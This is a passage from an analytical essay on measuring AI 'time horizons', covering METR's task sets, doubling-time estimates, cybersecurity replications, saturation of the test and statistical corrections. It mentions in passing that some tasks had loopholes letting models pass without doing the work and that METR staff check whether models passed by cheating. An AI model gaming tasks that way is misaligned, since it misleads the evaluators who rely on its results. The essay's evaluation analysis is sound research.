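The evidence for a correction of this size is weak, though. With only four timings for the easiest tasks, the 95% interval for their average runs from 6 minutes to 3 hours. If the true average were 6 minutes, the same correction would give a doubling time of less than 80 days. The timings are good evidence that the easiest tasks are mislabelled, but there are too few to estimate precisely how much of the fast growth the mislabelling explains.

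Kwa and colleagues also did not time any tasks in the second range, 15 minutes to an hour. Its assumed length of 30 minutes is probably too short as well, since supposedly easier tasks took 33 minutes on average. The rough correction above treats tasks in this second range as taking about 75 minutes. Differences in scaffolds may also have contributed to the gap, because METR ran the models itself on its own tasks but took the SWE-bench results from a public repository.

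### Maintainers' judgement instead of automated tests

A horizon also depends on what counts as success, and automated tests can pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

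They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. They also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. METR considers the difference in level solid but the evidence for a difference in growth weak. When it included only models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference in growth also varied across the three projects. Approval rates rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than automated scores in Sphinx, a documentation tool, but 12.1 points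 a year faster in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

Even if the 9.6-point gap is real, it doesn't show that maintainers became harder to satisfy as models improved. METR's figures imply that automated scores rose about 28 points a year and that adjusted approval rates averaged just under 60% of those scores. If maintainers had approved that same share of every model's passing changes, approval rates would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly than automated scores, which is slightly more than the measured gap.

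An error of this kind would shorten time horizons without changing their growth rate much. To win approval half the time, a model would have to pass the tests about 86% of the time. Its horizon would be about six times shorter by the odds equation with β = 1. This factor would be the same for all models if maintainers rejected the same share of passing changes on short and long tasks, an assumption the study did not test.

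METR does not regard the lower approval rates as a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt at each issue and could not respond to a reviewer, which a human developer normally can. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems.

### Other kinds of work

Differences between domains can be much larger than a factor of six. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the version of Kwa's statement on METR's site, summarises what METR found when it applied the method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but in visual computer use, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Kwa also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

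METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the comparison found similar exponential trends in the other domains, but at different levels. If time horizons for computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, they are 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or three to four years at seven months per doubling. A forecast for office work based on software horizons would therefore get the growth rate roughly right but could be wrong by years about when a given horizon is reached.

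The comparison only makes sense where success falls as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, found that the time a task takes people only partly predicted whether models failed. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for AI agents. But 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones were hard for agents too, because even a quick task can require a lot of looking and clicking. Longer tasks did take the agents more steps. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends from software carry over only partly to computer use.

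A weak link between length and success affects the growth rate as well as the level. Taking logarithms of the odds equation and rearranging it gives

log h = log t + (log-odds of success on tasks of length t)/β.

For a fixed task length t and a constant β, growth in the log horizon therefore equals growth in the log-odds of success divided by β. When β is 1, doubling the odds of success doubles the horizon. When β is 0.25, doubling the odds multiplies the horizon by 16. Two domains in which success rates improve equally fast can have very different horizon doubling times, and the domain where task length affects success less (a smaller β) will appear to progress faster. Errors in the log-odds, which come from errors in the success rates, are also divided by β, so a small β magnifies them.

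The mistimed SWE-bench tasks had this effect. Their real times spanned a fourfold range but their labels spanned a 31-fold range, which made every model's curve flatter. METR's own tasks may have a milder version of the problem, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

The method can't measure a horizon if task length doesn't predict success. SWE-Lancer is a set of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with real payouts totalling over $1 million. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing. If hours don't predict success on these jobs either, β is zero and the fitted curve is flat, so it never crosses 50%. Alternatively,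 freelance prices may be a poor guide to hours, and checking this would require timing people on the jobs.

### Replications in cybersecurity

Three groups outside METR have applied the method to offensive cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five existing benchmarks, with tasks that would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. Horizons doubled about every five months, and the best models in mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes. Peters describes the work as a rough research note, written mainly to learn the method.

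Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested its tasks with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026.

The levels in these two studies are not comparable. Going from six minutes to three hours takes 4.9 doublings, and only about seven months separate the two sets of models, so joining the results would give a doubling time of about six weeks. That is far shorter than either study found on its own tasks. Errors in level cancel only within a study, so a growth rate has to be calculated from models measured on the same test.

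The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has its own set of cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. When any one model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

A leave-one-out check shows whether the trend depends on a single unusual model, but it can't detect an error in the tasks, because the remaining models all took the same test. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, the newest models' horizons will be too long whichever model the analyst removes.

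AISI's estimate has also changed by more than the leave-one-out range would suggest. In November 2025 it was eight months. AISI interprets the change as an acceleration but notes that the earlier estimates are based on even fewer models.

The token limit in AISI's tests probably makes growth look too slow. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text, to keep results comparable over time. It reports that recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget, so the limit lowers the newest models' scores most, and this error doesn't cancel out in the slope.

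### How far the growth rates agree

The table collects the doubling times. AISI calculated the last one from METR's results, for comparison with its own.

| Analysis | Tasks | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | METR's tasks | 2019–2025 | 50% | 6.8 |
| Kwa and colleagues | METR's tasks | 2024 | 50% | 4.7 |
| Kwa and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | late 2023–2024 | 50% | 2.3 |
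| Peters | Cybersecurity | about 2020–2025 | 50% | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 2019–2026 | 50% | 9.8 |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 2024–2026 | 50% | 5.7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | late 2024–early 2026 | 80% | 4.7 |
| AISI, from METR's results | METR's tasks | late 2024–early 2026 | 80% | 4.2 |

All the estimates show rapid growth. A single benchmark would be weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the ratio between the SWE-bench horizons and METR's changed about ninefold in 13 months, and an error that large could produce a convincing trend by itself. But several groups using different tasks and different experts are unlikely to have all made errors that large in the same direction.

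The exact rate is much less certain. Peters and Lyptus studied the same field over similar periods with the same basic method, but their long-run doubling times differ by a factor of two. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its own trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes.

The cyber and software estimates for models since 2024 agree most closely, ranging from 4.2 to 5.7 months excluding the SWE-bench figure. However, these estimates are not independent. They cover many of the same models, and nearly all the tasks can be graded by a computer, so the bias from training on such tasks could speed up all the trends together, and the estimates would still agree.

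## METR's measurements in 2026: new tasks and scores near the test's limit

METR learned how much the choice of tasks matters when it revised its test in January 2026. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the removed and changed tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

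METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to their scaffolds.

### The effect of the new tasks on the growth rate

| Models released | Doubling time, old test (days) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (days) |
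|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023–2025 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024–2025 | 109 | 89 |

A fall from 165 to 131 days means that the growth rate since 2023 went up by about a quarter, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year. Progress had not changed between the two calculations, and they cover nearly the same models. The horizons of individual models changed by different amounts:

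| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
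| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

The November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about two years apart. Their horizons are 5.1 doublings apart on the old test, or one doubling every 4.8 months, and 6.5 doublings apart on the new test, or one every 3.8 months. Nearly 90% of the difference between the tests comes from GPT-4's lower score on the new one. A forecaster who saw only the new doubling time might mistakenly think that the latest models had done better than expected.

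The switch to Inspect seems to explain little of this. METR ran five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, where GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes, compared with 6.0 under Inspect. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR also ran the March version of GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria, and its horizon still fell by 35%.

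The doubling time for the full period stayed the same partly because METR reused the old horizons of the three earliest models. A model's score also affects the slope of a fitted line more when its release date is further from the average date. GPT-4 is at the start of the series since 2023, so a lower score makes that line steeper, but it is near the middle of the series since 2019, so a lower score moves that line down without changing its slope much. However, METR found that the full series now fits a straight line slightly less well.

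The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this doesn't show that chance could explain the change. The interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the original 170 tasks are still in the test. Two estimates that share most of their tasks should differ by much less. As a rough calculation, if every task counts equally and only the sampling of tasks matters, the two growth rates should typically differ by about 0.6 of the old standard error. They actually differ by about 2.1 standard errors, more than three times as much.

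METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so give a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks when it enlarged the pool, but it considers the new test better overall.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals around recent horizon estimates. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval, for example, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have times measured from successful human attempts, compared with 6 of 14 before, and the rest have estimated times. METR's bootstrap treats all these times as exact, so the intervals don't account for errors in the estimated ones.

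Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals around the horizons by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the 28% correction applied to the oldest model and the 47% correction to the newest, the rise across the series would change by only 0.2 doublings.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and saturation

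Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks, many of which have only estimated completion times.

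By then METR's test was nearly saturated. To measure a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks shorter and longer than the horizon. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. No task in the test is longer than 30 hours. With so little data beyond the horizon, the fitted curve depends heavily on results from shorter tasks. A model that solved every task on every attempt would have no finite horizon.

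This also explains why the interval is lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Opus 4.6 succeeded on many tasks of a few hours, which rules out a very short horizon, but very few tasks were long enough to rule out a very long one. If a bootstrap resample leaves out most of the long tasks the model failed, the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

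More attempts at the same tasks would help little, because models often pass or fail a given task consistently. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The point estimates rise by 1.2 doublings from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, or one doubling every two months. Given the published intervals and the same correlation of 0.40 between models' errors as before, the 95% interval for that increase runs from about −0.5 to 2.9 doublings. The two scores alone are therefore consistent with anything from no progress to a doubling time of less than a month.

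In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks as taking people 16 hours or more. Statisticians call such a result censored because it gives a limit instead of a value. Plotting it as exactly 16 hours would bias the growth rate downwards, and leaving it out would remove the newest model from the trend. A better fit would assume only that the horizon is probably above 16 hours.

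### How much the analysis changes the Opus 4.6 estimate

The same shortage of long tasks makes the estimate sensitive to how METR analyses the results. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions uses Opus 4.6 as its main example because that model had the longest horizon at the time.

The logistic curve is one source of this sensitivity. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If a model passes only 90% of the tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the fit can raise the probability of those failures only by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one, so failures on easy tasks shorten the 80% horizon and lengthen the 50% horizon.

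METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the change improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The same change had little effect on other models' 50% horizons.

The real results give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. By the odds equation, β is about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a β of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 56%. If that rate were ten percentage points higher, which is equivalent to about three of the 31 longest tasks, and β stayed the same, the 50% horizon would double to 24 hours.

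METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, curves that use local averages instead of a formula, and one that gives all models the same β. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The version with a shared β did best, which suggests that estimating a separate β for each model adds more noise than information.

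The regularization mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had also flattened the curves, because the fitting program subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which pulled the slope β towards zero. This made 50% horizons too short for weak models and too long for strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. For recent models the error was at most 0.3 doublings, a quarter of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

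About 15% of the tasks are public, so METR recalculated the horizons from the private ones alone. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

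A drop like this could mean that a model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in its simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program run better. METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

### Correcting for noise in the task lengths

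METR is least sure about the effect of errors in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Such overestimates make the strongest models' horizons too long.

As a simple check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", a method that adds more noise to the data, measures how much the result changes, and projects that change backwards to estimate the result without noise. METR applied it in four steps.

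1. It estimated how noisy the task lengths already are. On a natural-log scale, the standard deviation is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human times, and 1.05 for a task with only an estimated length. METR treated the SWAA times as exact.
2. It added random noise with λ times the variance already present, so the total variance became 1 + λ times the original. It made 200 noisy copies of the data for each value of λ and recalculated the horizon from every copy.
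3. It fitted the equation (horizon with added noise)/(original horizon) = exp(cλ), where c measures how fast the horizon grows as noise increases.
4. It set λ to −1, which makes the total variance zero. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−c).

For Opus 4.6 the corrected horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, which is 36% shorter. This implies a c of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by 57% on average, but the 95% range across individual simulations ran from no change to a 150% increase. The method also assumes that the pattern seen when adding noise continues when noise is removed, and no data can test that directly. METR could not rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60%.

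The table collects the effects on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Horizon (hours) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0 |
| Long tasks capped at 8 hours | about 10.5 | −0.2 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 | −0.4 |
| SIMEX correction | 7.6 | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX correction | 5.3 | −1.2 |

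All of these values are within the published interval, though the last is at its very bottom, and all are lower than the original estimate. Most of the changes affected earlier models much less, and the SIMEX correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. If the corrections are right, the original analysis overstates the newest horizons more than earlier ones, which makes growth look too fast.

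### How far one new score should move the trend

A halved horizon for the newest model has a limited effect on the fitted growth rate, and the size of that effect depends on the length of the series. For n models released d months apart, an error of e doublings in the last score changes the slope by

6e / (d × n × (n+1)).

(This is the slope of the errors when all but the last are zero. The last release is d(n−1)/2 months after the average date, and Σ(t−t̄)² is d²n(n²−1)/12.)

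Suppose the last score is twice too high, so that e is 1. The table compares a short series with a long one.

| | Short series | Long series |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 8 | 20 |
| Months between releases | 2 | 4 |
| True doubling time (months) | 4 | 7 |
| True rise over the series (doublings) | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| Error in the fitted rise (doublings) | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Fitted doubling time (months) | 3.4 | 6.8 |

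The long series is less sensitive to a faulty score because the fit includes more models and the remaining error is small compared with a rise of 10.9 doublings. In the short series, the same faulty score makes growth look 17% faster. Someone who recalculates a recent trend after every release should expect changes of that size even when the pace of progress stays the same.

A forecast that starts from the newest score can get both the starting level and the growth rate wrong. Suppose the measured horizon is 12 hours, the true one is 6, and the target is 167 hours. The forecaster calculates 3.8 doublings at 3.4 months each and predicts a wait of 13 months. The true wait is 4.8 doublings at 4 months each, or 19 months. Four of the six missing months come from the wrong starting level and two from the wrong growth rate. Starting from the fitted line instead of the last score would reduce the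 error in the starting level.

An ordinary least-squares fit weights every model equally, even if one horizon is much less precise than the others. Opus 4.6's interval is 3.6 doublings wide and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 1.7. Weighting each score by the inverse of its variance, a common remedy, would give Opus 4.6 slightly less than a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weight. Giving the last score in the short series a quarter of the weight of the others raises the fitted doubling time from 3.4 months to 3.8.

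Waiting for another model also helps if its score is accurate. Adding a ninth, correctly measured model to the short series moves the unweighted estimate of the doubling time from 3.4 to 3.6 months. But saturation affects every strong model on the same test. If the last three of the eight scores are all double their true values, the fitted doubling time is 2.9 months, and adding more models with the same error will not correct it.

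METR does not test every important release, so each score it does publish has more influence on the estimated trend. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without horizons. A full test takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to check whether a model passed any tasks by cheating.

### The November 2026 update

In March, Cotra had doubted that her colleagues could build software tasks hard enough to keep measuring the best models through the end of the year. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. METR had added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original test, and some that are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially,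 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

Harder tasks can show whether saturation distorted the recent growth rate. If they give a doubling time close to the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 reported for models since 2023, saturation probably had little effect on the rate. This would not be fully independent evidence, though, because METR chose both sets of tasks.

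A trend that joins old and new results also depends on how well the two sets of tasks match in difficulty. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour on the old tasks, and another, released 20 months later, has a horizon of 32 hours on the new ones. That is five doublings, or one every 4 months. If the same model would get a horizon twice as long on the new tasks as on the old ones, the real rise would be four doublings, or one every 5 months. If it would get a horizon half as long, the real rise would be six doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

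The update also found that models are better at coding than at work that requires judgement, which is hard to score. Newsroom America reports, for example, that models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Models may be improving faster on tasks that a computer can grade than in judgement, because companies train them on such tasks. But results like the one for test design, where every model failed, don't give a growth rate to compare. A success rate of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so tasks that every model fails or every model passes can't be used to measure growth.

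The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is already very large. He compares data on work inside OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those factors were constant, the growth rate would be unaffected, but models would reach a given horizon on real work 20 to 21 months later than on tests, assuming horizons double every four months.

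Naam thinks the factors are increasing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation did. If so, the error is uneven, and METR's growth rate is too fast for real work. The evidence for a difference in growth is weaker than the evidence for a difference in level. Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements, and staff may give models harder work as they improve. June to October also covers only about one doubling if the horizon doubles every four months, so a twofold error in either horizon could create or hide a difference in growth.

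## Did progress speed up in 2024? Telling a change of slope from noise

In METR's first paper, Kwa and colleagues found signs that progress had sped up. The two newest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the long-run trend, and an early fit to models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months instead of seven. But the paper included only six models released since the start of 2024, and they wrote that the gap was difficult to distinguish from noise. The gap did persist when they changed their methods, for example by giving models partial credit. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope if the faster growth continued.

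A lasting change would bring the forecast date for a one-month horizon forward by about two years. The long-run trend put that date in late 2029, while the trend since 2024 gave a 50% chance that it would fall in 2027 or early 2028.

Kwa and colleagues also suggested a cause. Companies had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result, to train models to carry out long series of actions. This might keep growth fast, or growth might slow again once companies have made the easy gains.

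### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The 185-day doubling time seems to conflict with the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Horizons rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 39 minutes for o1 in December, doubling every 98 days. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and measured from there the doubling time is 180 days. So the fast growth within 2024 partly made up for a pause of about six months.

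Greenblatt's figures fall steadily, but the differences between them are small compared with the error in one model's score. Doubling every 185 days instead of every 210 makes the horizon only 18% longer after a year. Over the period from 1 January 2025 to GPT-5's release on 7 August, doubling every 135 days instead of every 210 makes it 50% longer.

Greenblatt also thought that a one-time jump at o3, in April 2025, could explain the fast growth that year. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, or one doubling every 204 days, which fits a jump followed by a return to the old pace. On the revised tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, the same models' horizons were 121 and 214 minutes, or one doubling every 137 days, which looks like a lasting speed-up. With only two models to compare, changing the tasks was enough to reverse the conclusion.

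Results from 2026 make a lasting speed-up much more likely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. The bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, which is also the lowest of METR's alternative estimates. Even at that figure, the horizon would have doubled 2.4 times in the year, or once every five months. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 was still about 129 days with models up to April 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months in November 2026.

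### How many models it takes to detect a change

A simple calculation shows why six models were too few. Suppose the doubling time has been exactly seven months and then drops to four. New models come out two months apart, and each measured horizon is typically off the trend by a factor of 1.5, or 0.585 doublings. This scatter is realistic, because a line that accounts for 96% of the variation in a series spanning nearly eleven doublings leaves about that much.

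The change adds 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107 doublings per month, to the slope. An analyst fits a line to the n models released since the change and compares its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope is

0.585 / √(2² × n(n²−1)/12),

and dividing 0.107 by it gives the expected size of the change in standard errors.

| Models since the change | Months covered | Standard error of the slope | Expected change (standard errors) | Chance of detecting it at the 5% level |
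|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.131 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.070 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 8 | 14 | 0.045 | 2.4 | 66% |
| 10 | 18 | 0.032 | 3.3 | 91% |

With six models, an analyst would miss a real change of this size two times out of three. Even if the fitted doubling time were exactly four months, its 95% interval would run from 2.6 to 8.8 months, which includes the old rate. With eight models, the interval would run from 3.0 to 6.2 months. The lack of a significant result in March 2025 was therefore very weak evidence that the pace was constant.

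The example makes the analyst's task easier by assuming that the old rate and the amount of scatter are both known. If the analyst must estimate the scatter from the same eight models, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.45 standard errors, and the expected result is just below it.

An analyst can get a stronger result by assuming that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended. If the change happens at the first of the six models, the expected change is 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.5. But this assumption excludes a one-time jump like the one Greenblatt suspected at o3. If horizons jumped by a factor of 1.7 and then went on doubling every seven months, the estimated doubling time would still fall to four months on average, as if the pace had changed. To tell a jump from a change of pace, the analyst has to let the new line start at any height, which takes more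 models.

METR's published confidence intervals don't settle whether progress sped up either. For models since 2023 on the revised tasks, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, well below the 196 days for the whole series. But the bootstrap used to compute it doesn't resample models, so the interval doesn't account for some models being unusually good or bad for their date, as a test for a change of pace must.

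### Choosing the break date after seeing the data

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knew in advance when the change would happen. In practice, people look at a chart and test for a break where it seems to bend. This produces false alarms, because random scatter always makes some dates look more like a break than others.

If an analyst tests ten possible dates at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests on one series share most of their data, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and cautious, divides the 5% by the number of dates tried. With ten dates, the threshold rises to 2.8 standard errors, and the chance of detecting the change with eight models drops from 66% to 33%.

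There are two good ways around this problem. One is to test the idea on models released after someone proposed it. Kwa and colleagues described a possible speed-up in March 2025, and results from later models have mostly supported it.

The other way to date a change of slope is to use the date of a known event. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares a single straight line with seven other curves. One of the seven has separate lines for reasoning models and for all other models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier part of the data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

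The two separate lines gave the best predictions overall for METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so both Greenblatt's jump and a change of pace seem to have happened.

This test is better than picking a bend by eye, though Epoch AI chose the curves after reasoning models had already done well. Several things also changed within the same few months, including the amount of reinforcement learning and the computing power that models use to answer a question, so the date of the break is better established than its cause. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

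The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of test. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results that predate reasoning models, so a speed-up there would be hard to detect.

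### Four shapes for the trend

Even if growth is now faster than before 2024, it could continue in different ways. The table describes how the main possibilities would look on a logarithmic scale.

| Shape | Logarithm of the horizon | Doubling time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | A straight line from 2019 | Constant, about seven months | The fast growth since 2024 was noise or a temporary boost, and horizons return to the old line |
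| Two joined exponentials | A straight line with one bend | Drops once, then stays constant | Doublings every four months or so continue |
| Faster than exponential | A curve that bends upwards | Keeps getting shorter | Very long horizons arrive years earlier |
| Levelling off | A curve that flattens | Keeps getting longer | Horizons approach a ceiling |

A straight line fits METR's data very well, but a good fit is weak evidence for any of these shapes. The usual measure of fit, R², is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and almost any steadily rising line accounts for most of the variation in a series that rises by eleven doublings. Suppose horizons double every seven months for nearly five years and then every four months for the last 14 months, with no noise. One straight line through the whole series would still have an R² of 0.99. Kwa and colleagues reported an R²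 of at least 0.96, so their data could easily contain a bend of that size.

Levelling off is just as hard to see early on. The logistic, the simplest curve that levels off, starts out almost exactly exponential. When the horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the original exponential. At 25% of the ceiling it is 25% below, which is still less than the typical scatter of one score. Fitting a ceiling to data from this early part is unreliable because small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings, and METR gives this as its reason for not using a logistic trend.

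### Moss's Bayesian reanalysis

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares the shapes most directly, using Time Horizon 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. Moss combined METR's two fits in a single statistical model based on item response theory. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random amount, and AI models' ability follows one of four curves over time: linear, quadratic, power-law or saturating.

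If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, and if ability grows quadratically, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The power law can curve upward or downward, and the saturating curve has a ceiling.

The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a range of values thought plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. If the model and the prior are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value is in that interval. The estimate is close to METR's 131 days and well below seven months.

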